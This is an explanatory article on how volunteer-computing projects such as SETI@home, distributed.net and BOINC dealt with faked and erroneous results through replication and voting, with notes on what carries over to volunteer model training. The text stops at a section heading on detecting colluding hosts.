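# Cheating and result validation in volunteer computing, and what carries over to volunteer model training

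## What is volunteer computing, and why must its results be checked?

Volunteer computing is scientific computing on devices whose owners donate computing time. A research group splits a large calculation into many small pieces, and volunteers install a program that lets their home computers work through the pieces and send back the answers. The method dates from the mid-1990s and has been used for prime-number searches, radio astronomy, protein simulation, climate research and particle physics. The researchers do not control the volunteers' computers. A machine may miscalculate, and some owners have sent in invented results to climb the public rankings of contributors, so the projects had to find ways to check the results. Volunteer model training, which means training a machine-learning model on computers that outsiders own and the organiser does not control, whether or not the outsiders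 are paid, has the same problem.

The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), which looks for very large primes of a special form, began in 1996. Distributed.net, whose members attacked encryption by trying every possible key, followed in 1997. SETI@home, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, that searched for radio signals from extraterrestrial civilisations, opened to the public in May 1999. Folding@home, a Stanford project that simulates how proteins fold, opened in 2000. SETI@home at first combined its science and networking code in one program. David Anderson (2022) recalls in *A brief history of BOINC* that all the volunteers therefore had to install a new version whenever the science code changed. In late 2001 and early 2002 he wrote the core of BOINC, a general platform that any project could use, and the first project based on it started in 2004. Anderson called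 volunteer computing "public-resource computing" until about 2005, and older papers use that name.

### One job, from telescope to database

SETI@home is what BOINC calls a project, an organisation with a server that sends out work. From 2006 to 2020 its main source of data was a seven-receiver instrument at the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico. Korpela, Anderson and colleagues (2025) describe in *SETI@home* how the team turned this data into jobs, the units of work that a project sends out (older sources say "work units"). A recorder stored 14 streams of data on disks, two for each receiver, and the team shipped the disks to Berkeley. A splitter program then cut each stream into 256 narrow frequency bands and into stretches of 107 seconds. One band over one stretch made one job, so a single stretch of all 14 streams gave 3,584 jobs. A point in the sky took about 13 seconds to cross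 the telescope's beam, so neighbouring stretches overlapped by about 20 seconds to ensure that a signal of that length always fell whole into at least one job.

Volunteers install a program called the BOINC client, which contacts the server when their computer, called a host, runs short of work. The server replies with one or more instances, each with a deadline. An instance is the copy of a job sent to one particular host. The host then downloads the data and computes at the lowest priority, so that the owner notices little. SETI@home's program corrected the data for up to 123,000 possible rates of frequency drift, since a transmitter on a turning planet would not hold a steady frequency. It searched for five kinds of pattern at 15 frequency resolutions. On Windows machines, the median job took about nine minutes with the most productive graphics-chip version of the program and over two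 hours on an ordinary processor. The program returned a short list, normally of no more than 30 detections. It also reported the best candidate of each kind even when nothing passed the threshold, so that the team could see whether it had worked properly.

*BOINC* (Anderson, 2018) lists four ways an instance can end: the host returns a correct result, the program crashes, the host returns a wrong result, or the host never returns anything because its owner has lost interest or switched it off. If nothing arrives by the deadline, the server abandons the instance and creates another. If a project checks results by giving the same job to several hosts, a server program called the validator compares the answers. Once enough of them agree, another program stores an accepted result in the project's database. SETI@home's database collected about 12 billion detections this way.

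Volunteers receive credit, the points that a project grants for completed work (Folding@home calls them points). BOINC's credit is an estimate of how many arithmetic operations the host performed. Project websites rank people, teams and computers by their total credit. Korpela and colleagues report that the rankings led some volunteers to run SETI@home on more computers, and some to buy machines with several graphics chips for the purpose. The points cost the project almost nothing and brought in a great deal of computing, but they also gave people a reason to seek credit without doing the work.

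### Whom the project can trust

A BOINC project trusts its own server, but it cannot trust a volunteer's computer, the computer's owner or any software that the owner has changed. Anderson's 2018 paper calls these computers "anonymous and untrusted". The project may know little more about an account holder than an email address, and its only information about the machine is what the machine reports. Anderson's earlier paper, also titled *BOINC* (2004), contrasts volunteer computing with grid computing, in which universities and companies share machines that they own. Those employers can dismiss someone who falsifies results, but a volunteer project has no such power over its participants.

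Volunteers take a risk by running a stranger's program on their computers. To protect them, BOINC requires programs from the server to carry the project's digital signature. BOINC's developers recommend keeping the signing key on a computer that is never connected to a network, so that even an intruder who takes over the server cannot send out malicious software. The signature proves where the program came from, but it does not protect the project from false results, because the project cannot tell whether the host ran that program, ran an altered copy, or ran nothing and made up the output.

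Wrong results have three sources, and SETI@home had all of them. The most innocent is faulty hardware. Some owners overclock their processors, running them faster than the manufacturer's rating, and an overclocked or overheated chip can make arithmetic errors while the computer otherwise seems to work normally. Anderson's 2004 paper says wrong results usually come from such malfunctions and occasionally from malicious participants.

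Badly built or altered software can also produce wrong results. A project that wants to use every kind of computer needs many versions of its program, and a bug may affect only one of them. By 2018, SETI@home had 86 versions of two applications. BOINC's "anonymous platform" feature also lets volunteers compile their own versions if the project publishes its source code. Volunteers used it to write faster code for particular processors and graphics chips, and SETI@home officially adopted many of these versions. But a volunteer's version may be faster because it computes incorrectly, so projects that allow such versions usually supply reference jobs with known outputs for volunteers to test against.

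Then there are deliberate fakes, in which an owner skips the calculation and submits something plausible in order to collect the credit.

Hardware faults, software bugs and cheating can all leave the server with the same thing, a file with wrong numbers in it. They differ in how likely separate computers are to return the same wrong answer, which matters for any check. An overheated chip tends to make mistakes that no other machine will repeat. A bug can produce the same wrong answer on every host that runs the faulty version, and people who fake results can arrange to send identical ones. A mismatch doesn't always mean that a result is wrong, because processors and mathematical libraries round numbers differently, and two sound computers may disagree in the last digits.

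The harm from a wrong result depends on the project. SETI@home could tolerate a fair number of them because the telescope covered most of its patch of sky more than once, so a signal missed on one pass might turn up on another. A search for prime numbers can tolerate fewer, because a single false "not prime" result can make it miss the number it is looking for.

### How large it grew

SETI@home's early membership figures count everyone who had ever signed up, so they overstate how many people were active. *The People's Supercomputer* (2000) reported about 2 million members in May 2000, of whom half a million took part steadily. *SETI@home reaches 3 million users* (2001) reported that the project passed three million on 7 May 2001. Korpela and colleagues put the peak number of active participants at about one million. Between 2006 and 2020, the number of active computers fell from 350,000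 to 140,000, but their combined speed rose from about 100 to 600 teraFLOPS (a teraFLOPS is a trillion arithmetic operations per second), mostly because home computers became faster and gained programmable graphics chips. The project stopped sending out work in March 2020.

Anderson's 2018 paper reported about 30 projects and 700,000 active devices across the field, with an average throughput of 93 petaFLOPS, or 93,000 teraFLOPS. More recent figures exist for single projects. LHC@home, from the particle-physics laboratory CERN, had 33,575 computers with recent credit and a speed of about 66 teraFLOPS on 19 October 2025, according to its *server status* page (2025). World Community Grid is a platform that IBM started for health and environmental research. Its *By project* page (2026) lists 7.8 billion results received from 819,837 members by 16 February 2026, but doesn't show how many of those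 members are still active.

In the LHC@home figures, only 1,535 users had recent credit, with an average of about 22 computers each. Two hosts may therefore belong to the same person, so a project that treats agreement between hosts as independent confirmation has to check who owns them.

Projects put up with all this because volunteer computing is cheap. Anderson estimated that a typical project spends on the order of $100,000 a year on servers and staff, and that several projects of that size averaged about one petaFLOPS each. Renting the same capacity from Amazon, at $0.24 an hour for 50 gigaFLOPS, would have cost $42 million a year, 420 times as much. The comparison slightly favors volunteer computing because it leaves out the machines and electricity, which the volunteers pay for. Still, projects could easily afford to check their results: one that ran every job twice would have paid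 about 1/210 of the rental price for each useful result.

### Why these jobs suited strangers' computers

SETI@home's jobs were independent of one another. No host needed another host's answer before it could start, and hosts never communicated with each other. If a computer disappeared halfway through a job, only that job was delayed, and the server sent it to someone else. A wrong answer affected only the result for one band and one stretch of sky, and the project could discard it without touching the rest.

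The files were small for the amount of computing they required. In the project's early years, a job involved a download of about 350 kilobytes, about ten hours of computing on a typical processor of the time, and an upload of about one kilobyte. A telephone modem could handle these transfers. Anderson considers volunteer computing less suited to work that has extreme memory or storage needs, or that uses very large files relative to the amount of computing.

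Projects also needed hosts to finish many jobs each month, but how long any one job took hardly mattered. Computer scientists call this high-throughput computing. For such work, Anderson suggests a deadline of a few weeks, which allows for slow machines and for owners who go on holiday. Some projects waited much longer. Jobs at Climateprediction.net, an Oxford project that runs climate simulations, took six months on some computers, and BOINC added a way for hosts to send in partial results and earn partial credit. This extra time also makes checking easier, because a project can hold a doubtful result, send the job to another host and wait for a second result while other jobs continue.

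### How a model is trained

A machine-learning model can be treated as a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training usually begins with random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step, the computer runs the model on a batch, a small sample of the training data, and calculates a single number, the loss, that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then works out how steeply the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly. The list of these slopes is called the gradient. To update each weight, the computer subtracts its slope times a small factor, the learning rate. With a slope of 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 2.00 becomes 1.97. The next step uses the updated weights and a new batch. A long training run takes many thousands of steps, each of which depends on the one before.

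Several computers can share the work of a training step. Each contributor holds a copy of the same weights and computes a gradient from its own batch, and the group applies the average to every copy. If three contributors find slopes of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 for the same weight, the average is 0.4, and all of them move that weight from 2.00 to 1.96. A gradient is as long as the list of weights, so for a model with a billion weights each contributor has to send a billion numbers at every step, or about two gigabytes at two bytes per number. An early SETI@home host sent a kilobyte after ten hours. Contributors can cut the traffic to about a hundredth if each takes, say, 100 steps alone on its own data and then sends only the total change in its weights, which the group averages and applies to the common model. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the longer they train separately, the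 less certain it is that the average of their changes will improve the common model as much as the same number of shared steps would have.

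## How did participants cheat, and how often?

One of the best-documented cases of faked work comes from distributed.net. In 1999 its members were trying to read a message that RSA Data Security, an encryption company, had locked for a contest called RC5-64. The message had a 64-bit key, so there were about 18 billion billion possible keys. Distributed.net's server sent out blocks of keys, and each host tried every key in its block and reported whether any unlocked the message. RSA offered a $10,000 prize. The winner would get $2,000, and distributed.net would keep most of the rest.

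### False reports in a code-breaking contest

In July 1999 an account with the motto "Russian Elbrus E2K is REAL POWER!" rose to the top of the distributed.net rankings. The E2K was a Russian processor design, and a working chip probably did not yet exist. On 18 July, Tuna Phish reported the account's speed in *Russian E2K cracking RC5*, a post on the technology forum Slashdot, as 2.7 billion keys a second, more than six times that of second place. Another reader said his home computer ran at about 1.25 million keys a second, so the account's reported speed equalled that of more than 2,000 such machines.

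Distributed.net did not recognise the fraud at once. A member of its staff replied in the same discussion that the work looked legitimate. The owner had told them that he was running ordinary Windows computers and a few others, all reporting through a single machine. The staff worried more that he was using computers without permission. A later comment linked to an announcement from David McNett, who ran distributed.net, that the speed came from a bogus client. As Patrizio reported for Wired in *CPU Contests No Trivial Pursuits*, the team had altered the client program so that it fetched blocks and immediately reported them as finished. (Patrizio put the claimed speed at more than 200 times that of a single Pentium III, but the Slashdot figures suggest a number closer to 2,000.)

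The lie was hard to check because the server can confirm that the key is not in a block only by having someone test the whole block again. A claim to have found the key is easier to check, since the server can just try that key. McNett told Patrizio that the contest would have been ruined if the team had received the winning key and reported that it didn't work. Everyone else would then have gone on searching the wrong keys.

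The false reports were unlikely to have covered the winning key. A week at the claimed speed would have marked about 1.6 quadrillion keys as tested, or roughly one in 11,000 of all possible keys. A computer in Japan found the key on 14 July 2002, according to eWeek's *Distributed.Net Team Deciphers Message Encrypted in RC5-64*, so either the false reports had not covered it or distributed.net had sent those blocks out again. A reader's comment in Slashdot's *distributed.net Contest Setback*, from January 2000, says that distributed.net did reissue blocks from clients it suspected.

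### What SETI@home reported in 2001

Press accounts from 2001 describe similar conduct at SETI@home. Someone altered the project's client so that it returned empty jobs. Separately, members of the SETI@home team at Ars Technica, a technology news site, ran a dozen accounts and used them to hold conversations with themselves. Those accounts may have returned honest results, but they show that counting accounts is a poor way to count participants.

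Biersdorfer's 2001 New York Times article, *The Search for E.T. Yields Earthly Cheats*, reported that fewer than 1% of SETI@home's jobs appeared to have been tampered with. That year David Anderson, who coordinated the project, said there had been about 20 bans. He also said that a cheating detector was not working, so both figures are probably based on the cases that staff happened to notice.

A group as small as the 20 people banned, out of three million members, could have produced close to 1% of the results. An altered client skipped the ten hours of computing and needed only the time to download a job and send something back, so it could return jobs far faster than an unaltered one. If half a million people were participating steadily, as in 2000, 1% of the jobs would have equalled the output of 5,000 average participants. Each of the 20 would then have had to return as many jobs as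 250 average participants.

Anderson also gave reporters an estimate of how much of the project's resources these problems took up, but the published versions differ. Wired reported him as saying that half went on security problems, including the lack of a firewall. Biersdorfer's New York Times article said that half went on finding cheaters, but only in some months. The Wired figure covers much more than cheating, because a server without a firewall is exposed to intruders who may have no interest in credit. If both reports are accurate, cheating took up half of the project's resources in the worst months and a smaller share over the whole period.

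Neither report defines "resources". It could mean the time of a small staff, which a few persistent cheats could easily fill, or it could mean computing power. Anderson told Biersdorfer that SETI@home had ended up processing each piece of data several times and comparing the results, "for a variety of reasons", and Korpela and colleagues say that running every job twice halved the project's effective computing power. That loss occurs even if nobody cheats. The phrase "some months" fits staff time better. On either reading, the figure of half measures the response to cheating and doesn't show that cheating was common.

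### How often honest computers fail

Participants who had no intention of cheating also returned wrong results. *Characterizing Result Errors in Internet Desktop Grids* (Kondo, Araujo and colleagues, 2006) examined how often this happened, using output from XtremLab, a BOINC project that measured how much processor time volunteers' computers had to spare. XtremLab's program ran arithmetic continuously, recorded every ten seconds how many operations it had completed, and uploaded a file every ten minutes. Between 20 April and 20 July 2006, about 4,400 hosts sent in 2.2 million files. The study focused on about 600 hosts that had each contributed more than a week of processor time.

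XtremLab's validator checked whether each file had the right format and whether its numbers were physically possible. On average, about 0.2% of a host's files failed. The worst host failed on almost 10% of its files. Around 35% of the hosts returned at least one bad file in the three months, and about 80% of those had an error rate of 0.5% or less. The worst tenth of the hosts with errors produced 70% of all the errors.

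Even a 0.2% error rate can spoil many calculations when each depends on many jobs. If one wrong job makes a batch of 100 useless, and errors occur at random, about 18% of batches will fail.

The errors were also intermittent. Many hosts ran for long periods without a fault and then produced several, and about half of the hosts with errors were different from one week or month to the next. A bad result is therefore not a reliable sign of a bad participant. Kondo and colleagues calculated that if a project banned every host after an error and discarded its earlier work, it would lose about 40% of its valid output. Banning only the worst tenth would remove 70% of the errors and lose less than 5% of the output.

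XtremLab's jobs had no single right answer, because each file described the computer that produced it. These figures therefore leave out any file whose numbers were wrong but plausible, including any that were carefully invented. Kondo and colleagues also could not tell whether a bad file came from faulty hardware, altered software or malice. They thought broken uploads were an unlikely cause, because BOINC checks the length of each transfer and resumes it after an interruption.

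The conference version, *Characterizing Result Errors in Internet Desktop Grids*, published a year later (2007), describes the errors more narrowly, as the result of input or output failures, meaning problems reading or writing data. By that description, the 0.2% figure mostly measures how often files were damaged, and the study provides little evidence of how often processors make calculation errors.

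Both versions report that errors on different hosts were unrelated. The 2006 version tested this by checking whether pairs of hosts failed in the same ten-minute period. The result is evidence against a common cause such as a server fault, but it doesn't show that two hosts with the same faulty program would return different wrong answers. XtremLab could not have tested that, because no two of its hosts were supposed to return the same file.

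### Memory errors in volunteers' graphics cards

A more direct test of hardware took place on Folding@home. The consumer graphics cards of the time had no error-correcting memory, which detects and repairs bits that have changed by accident. A wrong bit in a video game may spoil one pixel for a fraction of a second, but a protein simulation may carry the error into every later step.

Haque and Pande (2009), in *Hard Data on Soft Errors*, wrote a program that fills part of a graphics card's memory with known patterns, reads them back and checks for differences. Some patterns exposed far more faults than others. The most sensitive test wrote one pattern to every twentieth location and its opposite to the locations in between, to reveal disturbances from neighbouring memory cells. The program also tested the card's arithmetic. Each complete run usually covered 64 megabytes, took between one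 and five seconds, and counted as either a pass or a failure.

The program ran 4.6 billion times on more than 20,000 volunteers' cards. Among the roughly 4,800 cards that had completed at least 300,000 passes, about two-thirds had failed at least once. Most of these failed about two passes in 100,000, or one every 14 to 69 hours of continuous testing. About 2% of the cards failed more than one pass in 10,000, and Haque and Pande thought these were probably defective.

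To check that the program was not reporting false errors, Haque and Pande ran it on cards in temperature-controlled rooms with reliable power. One consumer card completed over 93,000 passes, and eight cards built for scientific computing completed 1.48 million between them, all on larger areas of memory. None produced an error. If the eight scientific cards had been no better than the volunteers' cards, the chance that all eight would be error-free would have been about one in 6,600. The difference could be due to better-made cards or to better conditions in machine rooms than in volunteers' homes, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

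Haque and Pande found little sign that overclocking or heat caused the errors in Folding@home graphics cards, although slightly more than half of the cards were overclocked. They measured information gain, which is how much knowing one fact about a card reduces the uncertainty about its failure rate. A fact that perfectly separated cards with errors from those without would have scored 0.89 bits. Chip design scored 0.453, overclocking scored 0.075, and time of day, which stood in for room temperature, scored 0.041. About 90% of cards with the newer of two chip designs never failed, and the rest failed about a tenth as often as was typical of the whole sample.

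Overclocking may still cause some errors. When Haque and Pande raised the memory speed of a card in their laboratory, it began to produce errors. For the volunteers' cards, they knew only the speed of the processing units, and had to assume that owners who raised it had usually raised the memory speed too. Time of day is also a crude guide to how hot a chip gets inside its case. Even so, the finding means that a project cannot expect error-free results just because its volunteers don't overclock their cards.

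How much the memory errors harmed the science remains unclear. Haque and Pande found only a weak link between cards that failed the memory test and simulations that stopped early, and they called the result inconclusive. Simulations stop early for other reasons too, including a bad initial set-up, and Folding@home's client did not report some of the errors to the server. The comparison also could not detect simulations that ran to the end with a wrong number in them.

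### Were fakes or honest errors more common?

Honest faults affected a far larger share of participants than cheating did. A third of XtremLab's long-running hosts returned a bad file, and two-thirds of the well-tested Folding@home cards had at least one memory error. SETI@home, by comparison, had banned about 20 people out of millions. Even if its staff missed 99 cheats for every one they banned, the total would be only about 2,000 people.

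It is hard to say whether cheating or malfunctions caused more wrong results. The SETI@home figure is an upper limit on the jobs that looked tampered with in 2001, and XtremLab's 0.2% is the share of files that failed a basic check in 2006. The memory figures count failed tests, and nobody knows how many of those faults would have changed a real job's result. In 2004 Anderson blamed malfunctions for most wrong results. Korpela and colleagues, who reviewed the whole history of SETI@home in 2025, list hacking for credit as a cause only "in some cases" and give no number.

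That judgement is plausible, but a single cheat could submit many more bad results than a faulty computer. A faulty computer has to do the work before it returns a wrong answer, so its speed limits how many it can return. The distributed.net team did not have that limit, and one altered client briefly reported more work than any honest participant in the contest.

### Why people cheated

Nearly all of the evidence on motive suggests that participants cheated to climb the rankings. Biersdorfer wrote that SETI@home's cheats seemed to want only a high place on a web page. The distributed.net team gained first place and, as Patrizio put it, "temporary bragging rights". The team cannot have been after the prize, because a client that tests no keys has no chance of finding the right one. The faster the client discarded blocks, the more likely it was that nobody would win.

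The same rivalry also motivated people who did not cheat. John Kole, a programmer at Hewlett-Packard, ran SETI@home on up to a dozen of the company's powerful servers, with his managers' knowledge, and finished 35,000 jobs in two months. He told Patrizio that he had seen teams from Sun Microsystems and Silicon Graphics near the top and wondered whether he could catch them. His total would have looked extraordinary to anyone who did not know about the servers, so a project that looks for cheats among unusually productive participants could wrongly suspect someone like him.

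Money mattered much less in these early projects. The prime-number search GIMPS offered a chance at large cash prizes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and one participant had already collected $50,000. Yet in a poll on the project's site, only 2% of participants said they joined for financial reward, while 26% said they joined because it was a good use of idle computer time. People may understate their interest in money, and the poll was not a survey of cheats. Later misconduct included inflated credit claims, gaming of Folding@home's points and theft of credit for money. Armin Lenz, a former executive at a commercial distributed-computing company, told Biersdorfer in 2001 that any incentive would invite cheating, whether it was "stats, money or giveaways".

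None of these cases involves someone who set out to spoil the science. Perhaps few people wanted to, since there is little to gain from hiding a radio signal or a prime number. But the known cases are also a biased sample. Someone who cheats for rank has to appear in the rankings, where competitors will look closely at the totals, while a saboteur could return a few false results from a low-ranked account without attracting attention.

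Anderson told Biersdorfer that it was fairly easy to reject a cheat's work and cancel the account, although the person could then open another. Someone who cares about rank would still lose the total they had built up, but a saboteur would lose nothing of value.

### How much cheating went unnoticed?

We can't tell from the published figures how often participants cheated. If a project notices a fraction *d* of its faked results, the true rate is the observed rate divided by *d*. If SETI@home's staff had noticed fakes in 0.5% of jobs, for example, the true rate would have been 1% had they caught half of all the fakes and 5% had they caught a tenth. Anderson gave no estimate of *d*, and since he said that a detector wasn't working, there is no good reason to assume that *d* was close to one.

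The distributed.net case suggests that *d* could be low for a careful cheat. The team claimed the speed of thousands of computers, advertised a processor that most readers doubted was real, and took first place by a factor of six. The staff still concluded at first that nothing was wrong. If the same client had reported three times the true speed of one home computer, they would have had no reason to investigate.

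Fake results are also easiest to hide when the correct result is usually "nothing found", as it was for almost every block of keys. At SETI@home, an empty result would later have looked suspicious, because the program always returned its best candidates. But a cheat could still have invented a few weak candidates that would have passed a check on format and range like XtremLab's.

There is some reason to doubt that undetected cheating was enormous. The known cheats wanted credit. A small amount of fake credit would not have moved anyone far up a ranking with millions of names, and a large amount would have drawn rivals' attention. This argument applies only to people who wanted to be seen near the top, and it fails if one person spread fake work over a dozen accounts to raise a team's ranking. To measure cheating among everyone else, a project needs a second answer to the same job from a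 computer that the first participant does not control.

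## How does repeating a job on several computers expose a false result?

Volunteer projects can get a second answer by replication, which means giving the same job to two or more hosts and comparing the results. SETI@home was already sending duplicate data to volunteers in 1999, because it had too little telescope data to give each of them different work. BOINC later made replication a standard procedure. A project that uses replication sets a quorum, the number of results that must agree before the server accepts one.

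### From the first instance to an accepted result

The person who submits a job sets the quorum, the initial number of instances, and two limits at which the server abandons the job. Anderson explained in 2018 that the limit on failed instances stops jobs that crash the program on every computer. The limit on completed instances stops jobs whose results never agree, for example because the program gives a different answer on each run.

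The server sends the instances of a job to different volunteers. If a volunteer has already received an instance of that job, the server picks another job for them. Once enough results have arrived, the validator compares them. If more than half are equivalent, it selects one of these as the canonical instance, and the project treats that result as the correct answer. If there is no majority, the server creates another instance and tries again.

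Suppose a project uses a quorum of two and sends a job to hosts A and B. Host A reports a signal with a power of 24.1. B's owner skips the calculation and reports 31.7. The results disagree, but the validator can't determine which one is wrong, so neither host gets credit yet. The server sends a third instance to host C, which reports 24.1. The validator accepts that value and grants credit to A and C but not B. If B had also reported 24.1, the server would not have sent the job to C.

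If B misses its deadline, its result may arrive after A and C have agreed. The validator compares the late result with the canonical one and grants B credit if they match. The server keeps the canonical output files until every instance has come back or expired, so that the validator can make this comparison.

Replication also limits how much credit a host can claim for a job it did finish. Under the rules Anderson described in 2004, each host claimed an amount of credit, and the project granted all hosts with correct results the average or the minimum of their claims. BOINC later used a weighted average that reduces the effect of unusually high or low claims.

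This check depends on B and C being unrelated. If C's owner is working with B's and also reports 31.7, the validator accepts the false value. B and C receive credit, and A, which did the work, receives none.

### How often a false result gets through

The risk depends mostly on how many hosts would return the same false result. Let *f* be the share of instances that go to cheats who all return an identical fake for a given job, and assume that every other host is correct. With a quorum of two, the fake can win in two ways. Both of the initial instances may go to cheats, which has probability *f*². Alternatively, one may go to a cheat and one to an honest host, with probability 2*f*(1 − *f*), and the tie-breaker may then go to another cheat, with probability *f*. The total is:

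*f*² + 2*f*²(1 − *f*) = *f*²(3 − 2*f*)

This is the three-vote case of a general formula that *Smart Redundancy for Distributed Computation* (Brun, Edwards and colleagues, 2011) gives for any odd number of votes. If the group of cheats receives 1% of the instances, the project accepts a false result for about 0.03% of its jobs, or 300 in a million, compared with 10,000 in a million without replication. If the group receives 10%, the project accepts a false result for 2.8% of its jobs. Replication therefore cuts the number of false results by a factor of about 34 in the first case, but by less than four in the second. If the group receives half of all instances, voting gives no protection, and above half, voting increases the number of false results. A group with 60% of the instances would get a false result accepted for about 65% of jobs.

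Random errors do far less harm than coordinated fakes because they rarely match. Suppose 10% of results contain a random error, and two wrong results for the same job have a one-in-a-million chance of being identical. The server then accepts a false result in about three jobs in 100 million, compared with almost three in 100 if 10% of results were coordinated fakes. Random errors still waste computing time. If the server needs two correct results and one in ten is wrong, it collects an average of 2/0.9, or about 2.22, results per job.

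Two errors are more likely to match when a question has few possible answers. Brun and colleagues compare a job that asks whether 2² equals 4 with one that asks for the value of 2². Hosts that get the yes-or-no question wrong will all say "no", so their answers match. Hosts that get the other question wrong may return many different numbers, so the correct answer can stand out even if more than half of the hosts have failed. Random errors are very unlikely to match when the result is a long list of measurements, as in SETI@home.

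A quorum also discourages people from faking work for credit. If a member of a group fakes one of the two initial instances, the fake earns credit only if the other instance or the tie-breaker also goes to a member of the group. The probability of that is *f*(2 − *f*), which is about 2% for a group with 1% of the instances and 19% for a group with 10%. Someone who fakes results alone earns nothing unless the answer is easy to guess.

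However, *f* is a group's share of the instances, which may be much larger than its share of the accounts. If the server gives out new work as fast as hosts ask for it, a few accounts whose altered clients skip the calculation could receive 1% of a large project's instances. BOINC lets projects limit how many instances each host receives per day, which forces a cheat to register more hosts.

### What replication costs

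Replication takes at least half of a project's computing capacity, as it did at SETI@home. Tie-breakers add little more if most hosts are honest. With a quorum of two and fake results that all match, a job takes an average of 2 + 2*f*(1 − *f*) completed instances, where *f* is the fraction of results that are fake. The average is 2.02 when *f* is 1% and 2.18 when it is 10%. Korpela and colleagues report that SETI@home later reduced its overhead to a few percent through adaptive replication, which repeats fewer jobs for hosts with a record of valid results.

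Some projects used more copies than a quorum of two requires. Einstein@Home is a BOINC project that searches for neutron stars in data from radio telescopes and gravitational-wave detectors. In a post on the project's forum, *Far Far Too Much Redundancy!*, a volunteer called Betting Slip complained about a quorum of four, arguing that only 25 of every 100 computers were doing any real work. Betting Slip thought that SETI@home was equally wasteful and that no project needed more than three copies.

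The complaint may have confused the quorum with the number of initial instances. Canon, Jeannot and Weissman, in *A Scheduling and Certification Algorithm for Defeating Collusion in Desktop Grids*, give SETI@home's settings as four initial instances and a quorum of three. An extra initial instance is a spare in case a host disappears. Betting Slip acknowledged that the larger number let projects grant credit sooner and clear files off their disks.

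Sending a spare copy can greatly reduce waiting. Suppose that 10% of copies never come back. If a project sends out two copies of each job and needs both, 19% of its jobs will have to wait for a deadline to pass before another copy is sent. If it sends out three and needs any two, only 2.8% of jobs will be delayed. But most jobs would have finished without the third copy, so the project gives up about a third of its remaining useful capacity to speed up a minority of them. For work that isn't urgent, the lost capacity matters more to the science than the faster results, although volunteers may be happier because they get credit sooner.

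Volunteers bear most of the cost. In January 2013, Einstein@Home averaged more than one petaFLOPS. *The Einstein@Home Search for Radio Pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 Discovery* (Allen, Knispel and colleagues, 2013) estimated that the electricity for that much computing would cost three to six million dollars a year. If a project of that size ran every job twice, the second copies would account for half the bill.

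### Adding votes only when results disagree

A project can reduce false results by raising its quorum, but it then runs the extra instances even for jobs on which every host agrees. Brun and colleagues proposed a more efficient method, iterative redundancy, in which the server keeps issuing instances until one answer leads the other by a fixed number of votes. With a required lead of four, the server starts with four instances. If all four results agree, the job is finished. If the split is three to one, the lead is only two, so the server issues two more instances. If both support the leading answer, the split becomes five to one and the server accepts that answer.

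The method works because votes on opposite sides cancel out. Suppose each host is right 70% of the time and all wrong hosts give the same answer. Each vote for an answer multiplies the odds that it is correct by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each vote against it divides the odds by the same number. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so a split of 106 to 100 is as convincing as 6 to 0. A lead of four gives odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, so the leading answer is correct about 97% of the time. The server can apply the rule without knowing how reliable the hosts are, but the project needs an estimate of their reliability to calculate how likely the leading answer is to be correct.

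Brun and colleagues compared three ways of reaching about 97% certainty with hosts that are 70% reliable. A fixed vote needs 19 instances for every job. Stopping as soon as one side has ten votes, which they call progressive redundancy, reduces the average to 14.2, and iterative redundancy reduces it to 9.4.

They also ran the methods on a BOINC system with 200 computers from PlanetLab, a worldwide research network. Each computation tested whether any combination of 22 true-or-false values satisfied a logical formula, and the server split it into 140 parts. They made the program return wrong answers 30% of the time. Unplanned failures lowered the computers' reliability further, to between 64% and 67%. Iterative redundancy still produced the most reliable results for a given amount of computing.

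Volunteers' computers are usually much more reliable than that, so a real project would save less. Brun and colleagues use a fixed vote to model existing BOINC practice, but a quorum of two with a tie-breaker only after a disagreement already works like progressive redundancy. The table compares that rule with iterative redundancy at 30% cheating and at more realistic levels. The percentages are the share of jobs for which the server accepts an identical fake, and the other numbers are the average instances per job. All are calculated from the formulas above and those for a fixed lead.

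| Share of instances that return the fake | Quorum of two with a tie-breaker | Lead of two votes | Lead of three votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03%; 2.02 instances | 0.01%; 2.04 instances | 0.0001%; 3.06 instances |
| 10% | 2.8%; 2.18 instances | 1.2%; 2.44 instances | 0.14%; 3.74 instances |
| 30% | 21.6%; 2.42 instances | 15.5%; 3.45 instances | 7.3%; 6.41 instances |

When 1% of the instances return the fake, requiring a lead of two removes two-thirds of the remaining false results for about 1% more computing. A lead of three removes nearly all of them but takes half as much computing again. When 30% of the instances return the fake, more than one in 14 accepted results is false even with a lead of three.

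The main disadvantage is delay, because the server has to wait for one set of results before it can determine whether to issue more copies of the job. In simulations by Brun and colleagues, jobs took 1.4 to 2.8 times as long to finish as with a fixed vote. There is no upper limit on the number of rounds. Hosts can work on other jobs in the meantime, so the delay wastes no computing time and matters only if the project needs a particular answer quickly.

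### When agreement proves little

Cheats can agree on a false answer without coordinating if the correct answer is usually the same. This breaks the assumption behind voting that hosts will agree on a false answer only by rare coincidence or by arrangement. In a prime search, for example, almost every number tested is not prime, so a host that always answers "not prime" will nearly always match an honest host and receive credit. When the search reaches a prime, two such hosts may get the job and agree that it is not prime. In that case *f* is the combined share of everyone who uses this trick.

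Anderson's remedy is to make the program return extra output that depends on intermediate results, such as a long number from a late stage of the calculation. A host could hardly guess that number without doing the work up to that point. If the number came from halfway through, a cheat could stop there and skip half the work. The extra output adds little to the upload, and it has so many possible values that independent guesses will almost never match, even when the answer itself is only yes or no.

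Repeating a job does not stop people who coordinate. They can collect many instances and look for enough copies of the same job to form a quorum. BOINC's rule of one instance of each job per volunteer makes this harder, even for someone who owns many hosts, but the rule applies to accounts, and one person can open several.

Someone with several accounts can also choose when to cheat. If the accounts hold 1% of all instances, they hold both initial instances for about 1% of their jobs. The owner can fake those jobs and compute the rest honestly. The fakes always agree, so they never cause a mismatch that might draw attention. A person seeking credit gains little, since this saves only about 1% of the work. The method suits a saboteur much better, because it places a false result in one out of every 10,000 jobs in the project and leaves each account with a perfect record.

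A shared bug can have the same effect as a conspiracy. Canon and colleagues count it as collusion, which they define as several hosts returning the same incorrect result, whether or not anyone intended it. By Korpela and colleagues' figures, Windows machines did 71% of SETI@home's computing, and one program version, for NVIDIA graphics chips, did 71% of that, or about half of the project's total. If a bug had made this version return the same wrong answer on every host, a quorum of two would have accepted that answer for roughly half of all jobs.

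### Detecting hosts that collude

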